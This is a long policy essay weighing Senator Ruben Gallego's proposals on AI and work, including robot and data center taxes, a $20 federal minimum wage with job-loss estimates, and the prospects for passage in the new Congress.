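Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Introduces Legislation to Crack Down on Billionaire Tax Loophole* (2026) announces a narrower bill, the ROBINHOOD Act. Very rich people can live on loans backed by their shares instead of selling them. The bill would treat such a loan as a sale for anyone with an income above $100 million or assets above $1 billion. A founder who paid almost nothing for shares now worth $2 billion and borrows $50 million against them would owe about $11.9 million at today's top rate. The heirs' exemption would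 still cover gains that people don't borrow against.

None of this would much affect the insurer's choice between a claims handler and software, because its shareholders would owe the same rate on their gains either way. Higher taxes on investors can make it harder for companies to raise money, but pension funds, retirement accounts and foreigners own most American shares and generally pay no US capital gains tax. The case for the tax is therefore mainly about fairness and revenue. The Trump administration, by contrast, has proposed a new capital gains tax break. A Democratic National Committee press release, *Trump-Vance Administration Proposes Another Massive Tax Handout for the Ultra-Rich* (2026), attacks the proposal and cites a report that the richest tenth of Americans would get more than 97 percent of the benefit.

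### When does a robot tax make sense?

Economists usually advise against taxing the machines and materials that companies use. The classic argument, which Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees made in 1971, is that a government that wants to help people who lose from a new technology should let companies produce as much as they can and then redistribute the income. If a tax stops a company from using a machine that would save $100, nobody gets that $100.

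The argument for a robot tax starts from a weakness in this advice. The income tax depends only on how much people earn, so it treats a claims handler whose pay fell to $45,000 because of AI the same as someone who has always earned $45,000 and is content with that. A robot tax helps the claims handler more directly by keeping up demand for work that machines could do, which raises pay for that work.

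A small tax is also cheap for the economy. At a rate of 1 percent, the only machines that companies give up are those that were barely worth buying, so little is lost. As the rate rises, they start to give up machines that would have saved a lot. As a rule of thumb, doubling the tax roughly quadruples the loss. The best rate is therefore above zero but low, and it depends on three things:

1. If machines mainly reduce the pay of people who already earn little, the tax should be higher.
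2. If companies buy far fewer machines when the price rises, it should be lower.
3. If workers can easily move to other occupations, it should also be lower, because they need less protection.

Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles focus on the third condition in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, older workers in routine jobs can't change occupation, but young people can still choose theirs. A robot tax helps the older group, but it also makes routine jobs more attractive to young people who would do better in other work. The best tax in the model starts at around 5 percent and falls to zero as the older workers retire.

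Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar figure in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) without assuming much about how the economy works. They use estimates of how industrial robots changed American wages at each income level to calculate the tax that best balances fairer pay against lost output. That tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also find that the best rate may fall as automation advances, even if inequality keeps growing.

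These results only partly support Gallego's idea. The case for taxing automation is fairly good for customer service representatives, who earn relatively little and may be too old to start a new occupation. It is weak for software developers, who earn three times as much. The case also depends on older workers being unable to change occupations, but payroll data so far show that AI has mainly harmed young people, who can. However, both papers were written with factory robots in mind. If AI learned to do most office jobs at once, young people would have fewer occupations to move into, and the best tax could be higher.

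A tax of this size would also do little to stop companies from replacing people with AI. If the insurer can replace $100,000 of labor with $3,000 of AI, as the spending data in *Payrolls to Prompts* suggest, a 3.7 percent tax would add only $111 to the cost of the AI. Even with a 100 percent tax, the AI would be far cheaper. A low robot tax can change decisions only where the machine and the worker cost nearly the same, as they may in a warehouse or a restaurant.

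### What counts as a robot?

Customs officers and tax inspectors can count factory robots because engineers define them fairly precisely, as reprogrammable machines that can move in three or more directions. Automation software is much harder to define, because the insurer's claims system, a spreadsheet and an email filter all do work that people once did by hand.

Congress could tax all AI use, so that it wouldn't have to determine which uses replace workers. A "token tax", for instance, would apply to the small units of text that AI models process. Token use is easy to measure, but both a nurse who uses AI to write up notes and a company that replaces its nurses with AI would pay the tax. Companies might also respond by using models that need fewer tokens for the same work.

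The government could instead tax job losses. Ramzanali's list includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for each displaced worker, both paid by employers. The surcharge would require proof that a machine caused the layoff, a problem Gallego's jobs program also faces. A general layoff tax would not, and the United States already has a weak version of one. States charge employers higher unemployment insurance taxes if their former workers claim more benefits. Raising the maximum rate would be simpler than defining a robot. But it would also penalize companies that laid off workers because they had lost customers, and make employers more cautious about hiring. It would also miss companies that cut hiring without layoffs, such as the insurer that stopped recruiting graduates.

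A third approach is to cut tax breaks for automation, as South Korea did. In 2017 its government proposed reducing, by up to two percentage points, a tax credit worth 3 to 7 percent of the cost of certain productivity-enhancing equipment. South Korea never taxed robots, though people often call this change the world's first robot tax. On a $1 million machine, the reduction comes to at most $20,000, or 2 percent of the price, which is within Costinot and Werning's range.

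South Korea still had more than 1,000 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the highest ratio in the world, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The change didn't end automation there, though companies might have bought even more robots without it. The lesson for Gallego is that reducing a deduction takes much less new law than creating a robot tax, because tax officials already know which purchases qualify.

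### A tax on receipts instead of profits

The data center tax is easier to define than the robot tax, but it could be much heavier than its 10 percent rate suggests. Consider a data center with $1 billion in receipts and $800 million in costs. It makes a profit of $200 million. A 10 percent tax on receipts is $100 million, which is half of that profit. In general, the tax takes a share of profit equal to the tax rate divided by the profit margin:

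| Profit on $1 billion of receipts | Profit margin | Share of profit taken by a 10% tax | Share taken by a 3% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 5% | 200% | 60% |
| $100 million | 10% | 100% | 30% |
| $200 million | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| $400 million | 40% | 25% | 7.5% |

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors low taxes on investment, use the same arithmetic in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*. They calculate that even a 4 percent receipts tax, well below Gallego's 10 percent, can equal 40 percent or 200 percent of net income.

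The tax would therefore be hardest on the smaller companies. Amazon's cloud business made about $40 billion on sales of $108 billion in 2024, so a 10 percent tax on those sales would have taken a little over a quarter of the profit. CoreWeave, a newer company that rents out AI chips, lost $863 million that year on sales of $1.9 billion and would still have owed about $190 million. Supporters can reply that taxing companies before they are profitable is partly the purpose. Casar argues that a tax on AI has to work even when employers dismiss people before AI companies make a profit. That is a good reason not to rely on the corporate income tax alone, but it doesn't explain why the rate has to be as high as 10 percent.

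Ending "all" deductions would be a far bigger change if Gallego meant it literally. The data center in the example would then owe the 21 percent corporate tax on its full $1 billion of receipts, or $210 million. With the excise tax, it would pay $310 million on a profit of $200 million, and companies would stop building data centers. He more likely means special benefits such as bonus depreciation. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* describes an earlier proposal of his as "stripping tax breaks for data centers", which fits this reading.

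### Who would pay the data center tax?

Data center owners would pay the tax, but they might recover it from their customers. To keep its profit at $200 million, the data center in the example would have to charge customers 11 percent more, raising its receipts to about $1.11 billion. It would then owe $111 million in tax and have $1 billion left.

Data center owners would probably bear much of the tax at first. They have already paid for their buildings and chips, so they would rather accept a lower profit than leave them idle. If computing capacity is scarce, they may already be charging as much as customers will pay. Over time, investors would build fewer data centers, so capacity would grow more slowly. Prices would rise until new projects were profitable again, and customers would then be paying most of the tax.

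Large technology companies can pass on a tax faster than this. After Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on certain digital revenues in 2020, Amazon raised its fees for British sellers by 2 percent and Google added a 2 percent charge to advertisements shown there. Neither company faced enough competition to make it absorb the cost.

Many of those customers have nothing to do with AI layoffs. Hospitals keep patient records in the cloud, and schools, banks and video services also depend on it. A hospital that runs its own servers would owe nothing because it has no receipts from them, but one that rents the same computing power from Amazon could pay 11 percent more. Some organizations would bring their computing back in-house to avoid the tax, even where the cloud was cheaper or safer.

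The increase would hardly matter to companies that replace workers with AI. The insurer's $3,000 of AI would cost at most about $3,330, still a small fraction of the cost of the labor it replaces. The data center tax is therefore a poor way to protect jobs but a better way to raise money, because a tax raises more when people don't change their behavior to avoid it.

### Which data centers, and where?

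Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, has offered the closest thing to a detailed version of Gallego's tax. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026), released in August, suggests taxing receipts at a low single-digit rate and ending bonus depreciation and some other benefits for new data centers. Wyden made further proposals in October, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026).

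Wyden's paper would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't serve the largest cloud companies, and small in-house IT departments of businesses that don't sell computing. For most companies, it would also exempt equipment from before 2024, when the AI building boom had barely begun. A data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay a fifth less tax as a result. None of these exemptions separates AI from other computing. A July bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would cover only data centers that use at least 20 percent of their capacity for AI, but Lautz and colleagues object that it doesn't specify how to measure that share. Measuring it could be hard because the same servers may run an AI model in the morning and a payroll system at night.

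Another difficulty is that some of the largest data centers have no customers. When Google runs its own AI model in its own data center, there are no receipts to tax. An independent company doing the same work for a client would owe the full amount. Wyden's staff would therefore estimate what the largest operators would have charged by adding a profit markup to a data center's costs. If those costs came to $800 million and the markup were 25 percent, the operator would owe tax on at least $1 billion. Gallego's tax would need a similar rule, or it would favor the companies he most wants to tax.

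Lautz and colleagues warn that such taxes could push AI investment abroad. Existing data centers can't move, but a new one in Canada could answer most requests from Phoenix without a noticeable delay. If it had $1 billion in annual receipts, its owner would avoid paying $100 million a year under Gallego's tax. That money could cover a lot of extra construction and electricity. Wyden's staff reply that the United States leads in advanced data centers and that obstacles other than tax may keep companies from leaving. Their argument is more convincing for a tax of 2 or 3 percent than for Gallego's 10 percent.

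Congress could remove much of the incentive to move data centers abroad by taxing computing sold to American customers, wherever the data center is. Wyden's staff leave open whether to tax foreign data centers this way, but they would tax data centers in space by withholding tax from American customers' payments. Gallego could apply the same rule to data centers in Canada. Foreign customers of American data centers would then need an exemption, or they would take their business elsewhere.

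Federal and state policy would also conflict. Between 38 and 40 states exempt data center equipment or electricity from sales tax, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson). Some politicians now want to end these exemptions. Washington State's governor, Bob Ferguson, proposes to end the state's last exemption for new data centers, which he expects would raise more than $25 million a year. In Texas, both the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico support ending such breaks, according to *James Talarico echoes Greg Abbott's take on data centers with new plan* (Hallas, 2026). Withdrawing a subsidy is easier to defend than adding a tax, since the industry has grown so quickly that it hardly seems to need the subsidy.

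### How much could the taxes raise?

Gallego's excise tax would raise $10 billion a year for every $100 billion of taxable receipts. To cover one million public service jobs at the lower estimate of $52 billion, data centers would need $520 billion of taxable receipts in the United States. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $330 billion in 2024. The market has grown very quickly since then, and a rule for companies that use their own data centers would add a lot to taxable receipts. Even so, the tax would probably pay for a few hundred thousand jobs rather than millions, and the rest of Gallego's plan would need money too. The excise tax would also lower companies' profits, and therefore their income tax, and Congress's estimators usually subtract more than a fifth of the revenue for that reason.

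Ending bonus depreciation for data centers would raise much less. Warner's bill would do this for AI data centers without a high environmental rating. Lautz and colleagues estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, an average of $3 billion a year, which is enough for about 57,000 public service jobs. Revenue would start at $6.9 billion in 2027 and turn negative by 2034, because companies that can't deduct a server's full cost at once would still deduct it over the following years. Such a measure could therefore pay for a temporary program but not a permanent one.

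Other senators have proposed different taxes for similar purposes. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described ideas ranging from token taxes to energy taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax the energy that data centers use, so that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", as she put it in the Miami Herald. Senator Mark Kelly's bill relies on AI and digital advertising taxes, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has planned a robot tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI*.

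| Proposal | What it would tax | Rate | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Data centers' receipts | 10% | Social programs or the minimum wage, depending on the account |
| Wyden | Data centers' receipts | Low single digits | People harmed by AI's economic effects, as a priority |
| Warren | Energy used by data centers | Open | Sharing AI's gains with families and workers |
| Kelly | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | In the bill | Worker programs and unemployment benefits |
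| Casar | Large AI companies | Rises with unemployment | Public jobs |

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center commentary, Gordon and Patel complain that the debate has moved to which tax to adopt before lawmakers have settled what they want to achieve. The criticism applies to Gallego's plan. If the main concern is strain on power grids, Warren's energy tax is better targeted than a receipts tax because it rewards data centers for using less electricity. If the aim is to keep people in work, lower payroll taxes would do more than either. A receipts tax is most useful for raising money from an industry that reports little taxable profit.

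For that purpose, a rate of 2 or 3 percent would be safer than 10. It would raise less at first, but it would take at most 15 percent of the example data center's profit instead of half, and it would give companies much less reason to build in Canada. Congress could raise the rate later if AI use and job losses both grew. Casar's design links the rate to unemployment so that it rises automatically, but a deep recession unrelated to AI would also raise taxes on data centers, just when some were losing customers.

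## Have wages stagnated, and what would a $20 minimum wage do?

The $20 minimum wage would probably affect more people than any other part of Gallego's plan. In his June memo, Gallego justifies it by saying the government has failed to keep ordinary Americans' wages and benefits in line with productivity, the value of what people produce per hour. He also told NOTUS that dealing with inflation requires higher wages.

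### Has pay fallen behind productivity?

Wages have stagnated, by the best-known measure. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that productivity grew by about 80 percent between 1979 and 2024, after inflation. Hourly pay and benefits grew by only about 30 percent for production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up roughly four-fifths of private-sector employees. But in 2008 Martin Feldstein, once President Reagan's chief economic adviser, found that average pay and benefits had nearly kept up with productivity, growing by 1.7 percent a year from 1970 to 2006 while productivity grew by 1.9 percent.

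Both results can be right. Feldstein used the average for all workers, including executives. If ten people earn $50,000 each and one gets a raise to $150,000, average pay rises by 20 percent, but the median, the pay of the person in the middle, doesn't change. Feldstein also adjusted pay for the prices of what businesses sell, which have risen more slowly than the prices of what workers buy. That adjustment is a good way to check whether employers pay for what workers produce, but it is less useful for judging whether a worker can afford the rent.

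Even among consumer price indexes, the choice matters a lot. The federal minimum wage was $1.60 in 1968. *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage* (Zipperer 2026), an Economic Policy Institute report, puts that at $12.62 in 2026 dollars. It would be about $15 using the ordinary consumer price index, whose older figures the government doesn't revise when it improves its methods.

The starting year matters as well. These rough calculations use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the median weekly pay of full-time workers, without benefits:

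| Period | Price index | Change in median pay after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 2014 | Consumer price index | Almost none |
| 2014 to 2025 | Consumer price index | About 12% |
| 1979 to 2025 | Consumer price index | About 12% |
| 1979 to 2025 | Consumer spending (PCE) index | 35% to 40% |

Growth looks better when benefits are counted, since they now make up about 30 percent of what private employers spend on an employee. But much of the increase went to health insurance. If an employer pays $2,000 more in premiums for a worker's same coverage, the worker's compensation rises by $2,000 but their paycheck doesn't change.

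"Stagnation" fairly describes typical pay from 1979 to 2014 if we use the ordinary index, but not in the years since. Gallego's claim that pay has lagged behind productivity is stronger, because it holds for the typical worker with either index. Weaker unions are one likely reason for the lag. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in 2018 that median pay still tended to grow 0.7 to 1 percentage point faster when productivity grew one point faster. Other forces were holding pay down at the same time.

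None of this settles what the minimum wage should be. The Economic Policy Institute has calculated that it would have been $21.69 in 2020 if it had risen with productivity since 1968, and Senator Murphy's office, which supports a $25 minimum, says it would be roughly $25 today. If the calculation starts in 2009, when Congress last raised the minimum, it would be only about $13. These figures also use economy-wide productivity, and a cook's output per hour has grown far less than a chip factory's. Restaurants still have to compete with other employers for staff, so cooks' pay should rise somewhat with everyone else's, but not necessarily at the same rate.

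The case for some increase is much easier to make. Zipperer calculates that the federal minimum wage has lost 30 percent of its purchasing power since 2009 and is at its lowest real value in 77 years. If it had kept up with inflation since then, it would be about $10.60.

### How the increase would work

Gallego would raise the minimum in steps from 2027 to reach $20 in 2030. Someone working 2,080 hours a year at the minimum would earn $41,600, up from $15,080 now. The October plan's press coverage doesn't list the steps, but Gallego's February bill, the *Give America a Raise Act* (2026), sets them out. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the first increase would come in April:

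| Date | Most workers | Full-time annual pay | Tipped workers, before tips | New hires under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $7.25 | $15,080 | $2.13 | $4.25 |
| April 2027 | $10.00 | $20,800 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| April 2028 | $13.00 | $27,040 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| April 2029 | $16.50 | $34,320 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| April 2030 | $20.00 | $41,600 | $12.50 | $12.00 |

Employers can pay the lower youth rate only during a new hire's first 90 days. The tipped rate would reach $20 in 2033, and the youth rate would take about a decade to match the regular minimum. The bill would also phase out the special certificates that let some employers pay disabled workers less than the minimum.

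After 2030, the minimum would rise every year by the growth in consumer prices or gross domestic product (GDP), whichever was greater. In a June speech, Gallego asked only that the minimum keep up with inflation, according to his office. The difference could become very large, because the bill doesn't say whether to adjust GDP growth for inflation. If unadjusted GDP grew by 4 percent a year and the median wage by 3 percent, a minimum that started at 67 percent of the median would reach 81 percent after 20 years. Zipperer recommends tying the minimum to the median wage, which would keep the ratio constant.

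### Who would get a raise?

Roughly 40 million Americans probably earn less than $20 an hour, based on recent wage surveys. Many will pass $20 by 2030 without a new law, because wages tend to rise. Zipperer estimates that a $20 minimum in 2030 would raise pay for 39.6 million workers, about a quarter of all workers. The estimate includes people earning up to $23, since employers often raise pay just above the minimum to keep experienced staff ahead of beginners. Affected full-time workers would gain an average of about $4,400 a year. About nine in ten affected workers are at least 20 years old, and more women than men would benefit.

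The effect would vary greatly by state. About 55 million people work in the 20 states that still use the federal minimum of $7.25, including Texas and Georgia. A third of them would get a raise, worth about $6,200 a year for full-time work. The typical raise would be much smaller than the full $12.75 an hour because hardly anyone in those states earns exactly the minimum.

Arizona's minimum wage is already $15.15, according to a fuller version of Boan's Center Square report, *AZ Sen. Gallego’s $20 federal minimum wage plan draws criticism* (2026). A law voters approved in 2006 raises it every year with inflation, according to Gluck's *Arizona minimum wage to rise in 2027* (2026). At 3 percent inflation, it would reach about $16.55 in 2029 and $17.05 in 2030. The first three federal steps would therefore not raise the minimum for most Arizonans, and the whole increase, about 17 percent, would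 come at once in April 2030. A smoother schedule for states like Arizona would give employers more time to adjust.

According to Boan, Gallego's plan projects that the increase would raise Arizonans' annual wages by just over $2,400. That is about $1.15 an hour for a full-time worker, which is plausible if many of those affected would already be earning close to $20.

### How many jobs would it cost?

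The most careful official estimate is for a smaller increase. In *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) studied a bill to raise the minimum wage to $17 by July 2029. It expected 700,000 fewer people to have jobs in an average week that year, or 0.4 percent of the workforce, and 400,000 fewer people to be in poverty. The bill would have directly affected 8.9 million workers who would otherwise have earned less than $17, and many of the 9.7 million earning just above that would also have gained.

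CBO estimates job losses by counting the workers whose pay would have to rise, calculating how much it would rise, and multiplying the increase by an estimate of how strongly employers respond. That last estimate is the most disputed. In its 2021 study of a $15 minimum, CBO assumed that employment of affected workers falls by 4.8 percent when their average pay rises by 10 percent. In a critique published by Common Dreams (2021), an economist objected that this was far above what most recent research had found. He put the losses at under 500,000 jobs, compared with CBO's 1.4 million. CBO has since updated its method.

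Even the 2021 assumption implies that low-paid workers gain as a group. If the wage for 1,000 people earning $15 an hour rises 10 percent, 48 lose their jobs and the other 952 earn $16.50. The group's total hourly pay rises 4.7 percent. In its 2023 study, CBO similarly expected affected workers to gain $238 billion over ten years from higher wages and lose $86 billion from lower employment.

Politicians from each party quoted the part of the CBO report that supported their position. A Senate HELP Committee press release from Republican Bill Cassidy warned of up to 1.4 million lost jobs, twice CBO's average estimate. The Office of Representative Bobby Scott (2023), a Democrat, said up to 19 million people would get raises.

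CBO's online calculator, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, covers minimum wages only up to $17. The main estimate for Gallego's proposed $20 minimum comes from the Employment Policies Institute, a conservative research group that shares its initials with the progressive Economic Policy Institute. Boan reports that the conservative group expects 2.3 million jobs to be lost.

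That figure is probably too high by CBO's own standards. In July 2023, the Employment Policies Institute (2023) used CBO's methodology to predict that a $17 minimum would eliminate over 1.2 million jobs. Five months later, CBO's own estimate for $17 was 0.7 million. If the group's figure for $20 is too high by the same proportion, CBO would arrive at about 1.3 million. This is only a rough guess, but it gives a sense of how the estimates compare:

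| Source | Increase | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, 2023 | $17 by 2029 | 0.7 million |
| Employment Policies Institute, 2023 | $17 | Over 1.2 million |
| Employment Policies Institute, 2026 | $20 by 2030 | 2.3 million |
| Zipperer, Economic Policy Institute | $20 by 2030 | Few or none |

Reason argues that Gallego's increase is sure to do more harm than the $17 bill because it is larger and faster. Its size is a concern because most American evidence comes from increases to less than 60 percent of the median wage. Zipperer projects that $17 would be about 58 percent of the national median wage in 2029, while $20 would be 67 percent in 2030.

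The best-known study in favor of higher minimums, published in 2019 by Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, covers 138 state increases between 1979 and 2016. The economists found that about as many jobs appeared at or slightly above the new minimum as disappeared below it, so employers seemed to have raised pay without cutting staff. The study found no job losses at minimums of up to 59 percent of the median wage.

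Employers can cover the cost of a higher minimum wage by raising prices or accepting lower profits. They also save money on hiring and training because better-paid workers quit less often. Higher prices somewhat weaken Gallego's argument about inflation, since a raise that helps a cashier afford groceries also makes some of those groceries slightly more expensive for everyone else.

Zipperer adds that lost jobs often take the form of longer gaps between jobs. A worker who goes from 50 weeks a year at $15 an hour to 45 weeks at $20 earns $36,000, up from $30,000. This is a good point about restaurants and shops, where people change jobs often, but it doesn't apply to someone who can't get hired at $20 at all.

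### California's $20 fast-food wage

California offers the closest test of a $20 minimum wage. In April 2024, the state raised the minimum at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour, about 74 percent of California's median wage.

Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer compared fast-food employment in California with the rest of the country from September 2023, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, to September 2024. Employment fell by 2.7 percent relative to other states. The gap grew when they accounted for earlier trends and for changes in other California industries. Their middle estimate was a loss of 18,000 fast-food jobs, about 3 percent of the state's total.

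Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, also compared California with other states, but found that pay rose by about 8 percent and employment did not fall. Zipperer reports that a May 2026 paper by Dube found a median employment effect of essentially zero. Zipperer's summary of the evidence is too favorable, because it cites a paper by Clemens and colleagues on prices but leaves out their estimate of job losses.

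Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Restaurants had six months' notice before April 2024, so some may have cut staff early, and a study that starts in early 2024 would miss cuts made before then. The choice of comparison also matters, because California was adding jobs more slowly than many other states. Adjusting for that weakness can easily turn a small estimated loss into none, or the reverse.

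I think the raise probably reduced fast-food employment slightly, by somewhere between zero and 3 percent. Even if employment fell by 3 percent, an 8 percent rise in pay would mean that fast-food workers together earned about 5 percent more. Customers paid some of the cost. Zipperer cites studies that found menu prices rose by 2.1 to 3.6 percent, or about 17 cents on a $6 hamburger.

A national $20 minimum would be easier to absorb than California's in one respect, because inflation will probably reduce what $20 buys in 2030 to about what $17 bought when California's law took effect. But California's law covers one industry in a high-wage state, while the national minimum would apply even to small shops and nursing homes in rural Mississippi.

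The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calculates that a rival bill from Representatives Ro Khanna and Delia Ramirez would set the minimum wage at up to 95 percent of the local median in the hardest-hit metropolitan areas. The bill is advertised as a $25 minimum but mainly sets the wage at two-thirds of the national median. Gallego's $20 would also be about two-thirds of the national median in 2030, so its effect in those areas should be similar. At 95 percent of the local median, employers would have to pay nearly half of local workers the same legal minimum, and there is hardly any evidence on the effects of a minimum that high.

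This is the best argument against a single national figure. Congress could set a lower minimum where wages are low, for example two-thirds of each state's own median. But workers in poor states, who would gain the most from $20, would then get less. Zipperer estimates that a single adult working full time at $20 an hour could afford a modest budget in half of US counties, which tend to be the cheaper ones.

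### Objections from Arizona

Danny Seiden, head of the Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry, told The Center Square that the market sets wages better than politicians do, and that labor shortages have already pushed pay "way above minimum wage". He mentioned signing bonuses for workers companies want to train. Where that is true, a $20 minimum would make little difference to employers. It would mostly affect workers the shortages haven't helped.

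Jon Riches of the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Phoenix, said that higher minimum wages tend to raise unemployment and reduce wages in the long run. Some evidence, including CBO's, supports the claim about unemployment. The claim about wages is much weaker, since both CBO and the California research find that pay rises for workers who keep their jobs.

Mike Huckins of the Greater Phoenix Chamber worries about entry-level workers and would rather improve skills, housing and child care. Katie Ratlief of the Common Sense Institute, another critic, also expects teenagers and other beginners to lose out. This concern deserves more weight than it did a few years ago, because employers in occupations exposed to AI already seem to be hiring fewer young people. Gallego's lower youth rate would help a little, but it ends after 90 days and excludes 22-year-old graduates. A $20 minimum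 would also make child care, one of Huckins's priorities, more expensive for many parents, because the typical child care worker earned only about $15 an hour in 2024.

Kelvin Wong, an economist at Arizona State University, sees a fairness argument for the increase but also thinks it would reduce employment. He suggested to Boan that few people would notice it, because only about 1 percent of Arizona workers earn $7.25. But the increase would affect workers who would otherwise earn less than $20 in 2030, a far larger group.

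### Would a higher minimum speed up automation?

Like Gallego's leave mandate, a higher minimum wage would make low-paid workers more expensive relative to machines. A hypothetical restaurant chain in Arizona could replace a full-time cashier with ordering equipment costing $40,000 a year. In 2030, at the state's likely minimum of about $17, the cashier would cost roughly $38,000 including payroll taxes, so the chain would keep them. At $20, the cashier would cost nearly $45,000, and the chain would save about $5,000 a year by buying the equipment.

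A robot tax would have to be about 12 percent of the equipment's cost to cancel that saving. That is more than three times the highest rate that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning's research supports.

Grace Lordan and David Neumark looked for this effect in *People Versus Machines* (2018), using American survey data from 1980 to 2015. They counted a job as automatable if it consisted largely of routine tasks, and studied workers with no more than a high school education. When the minimum wage rose by $1, the share of those workers in automatable jobs fell by 0.43 percentage points. Workers who had held such jobs were also more likely to end up without work or in a worse job, particularly older workers in manufacturing.

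The effect is modest. Gallego's increase in a state like Texas would be about $8 in the study's 2015 dollars, which would imply a fall of about 3.5 points. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the increases Lordan and Neumark observed, and the actual effect could be smaller because few Texans earn as little as $7.25.

Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan found in 2019 that higher minimum wages reduced employment in jobs built around routine mental tasks, such as cashier work. Other low-wage jobs grew at the same time, so few people lost work overall, but the wages of people who had been in the routine jobs fell behind.

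Higher minimum wages may also encourage companies to buy industrial robots. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang found in 2021 that Chinese manufacturers were more likely to adopt robots where minimum wages had risen. The effect would probably be smaller in the United States because factories generally pay more than the minimum, but a $20 minimum would affect jobs much higher on the pay scale than past increases did.

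Critics of minimum wages, including Boan, often mention the ordering kiosks at McDonald's. Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda studied data from almost every McDonald's in the United States from 2016 to 2020 and found that restaurants facing higher minimum wages did not introduce touch-screen ordering any faster than others. Those restaurants mostly raised prices instead. McDonald's was installing kiosks everywhere, which suggests that the technology had become worth buying at any wage.

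AI may work the same way in offices. Where it costs about 3 percent as much as the labor it replaces, as in *Payrolls to Prompts*, an employer will want it whether staff earn $17 or $20. Most office workers in jobs exposed to AI will earn more than $20 in 2030. The insurer's claims handlers already earn about $37 an hour, so the minimum wage would not affect the decision to replace them. The minimum wage matters more for call centers in low-cost towns, and most of all for restaurants, shops and warehouses, where automation and labor are closer in cost.

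Congress could raise the incomes of low-paid workers without making them more expensive to employ by expanding the earned income tax credit. Workers without children get at most about $650 from it for 2025. The credit gives employers no reason to automate, but taxpayers would pay for it, and some employers would respond by offering lower wages. A minimum wage prevents that, so the two work better together, with a minimum somewhat below $20 in the poorest areas and a larger credit to make up the difference.

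## Could any of the plan become law?

Most of Gallego's plan has no realistic route into law before January 2029, because President Trump can veto it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, according to Miller's *Balance of power latest* (2026), and the new Congress opens on January 3. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who side with them. NBC News expects them to finish with 259 of the 435 House seats, as Stevenson reports in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

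In June, NOTUS wrote that Gallego's proposals had no chance in a Republican Congress. The new House could pass any of them with Democratic votes alone. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if all 56 of their members agreed. If Trump vetoed the bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. With everyone present, that would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

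### What Gallego has done since October

Gallego does not appear to have introduced a bill for the jobs program, the robot tax or the data center tax since he published the plan. He promoted the plan to Phoenix reporters in October, but has since talked more about AI safety. In a November 24 interview about his technology agenda for the new Congress, he called for a ban on AI that teaches itself, safety tests before companies release new models, and an arms-control-style agreement with China and Russia. The Phoenix Focal's report on the interview, *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026), does not mention the jobs plan.

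Gallego also renewed his September call for a Senate select committee, this time to cover technology in general, and said it could write laws within six months. Such a committee might also help the jobs plan, because separate committees now handle jobs and taxes.

Bills that haven't passed expire when a Congress ends. Gallego will have to reintroduce his $20 minimum wage bill, and Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden and Greg Casar will have to reintroduce their bills on AI and work.

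The new committee chairs will have more influence over these bills than Gallego. In the 2025–26 Congress, he sat on neither the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance, nor the committee that handles labor law. Wyden is in line to lead Finance, and his staff's data center tax has a rate in the low single digits, not 10 percent. Gruenberg reports that Bobby Scott of Virginia will chair the House labor committee. Scott's minimum wage bill in the old Congress aimed for $17. If the committees start from their chairs' proposals, Gallego's figures will probably come down.

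### The filibuster and reconciliation

Senators who oppose a bill can prolong debate to prevent a vote, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending the debate normally takes 60 votes. The final vote needs only a simple majority, but many bills never reach it.

Tomasky (2026) argues in *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* that Democrats will fail, and help a Republican win the presidency in 2028, unless they do something about the filibuster. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the Senate, told Stevenson she doubts they will abolish it. Even without the filibuster, Trump could veto their bills, and a future Republican Senate could pass its own by a simple majority. Binder's argument is stronger for the next two years, though Tomasky's would be stronger in 2029 if a Democratic president were ready to sign the PRO Act.

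Chuck Schumer expects to become majority leader and is already planning for the 2028 elections. Further gains could bring Democrats close to 60 seats, according to Political Wire's *Schumer Plots a ‘Durable Majority’ That Flirts with 60 Seats* (2026).

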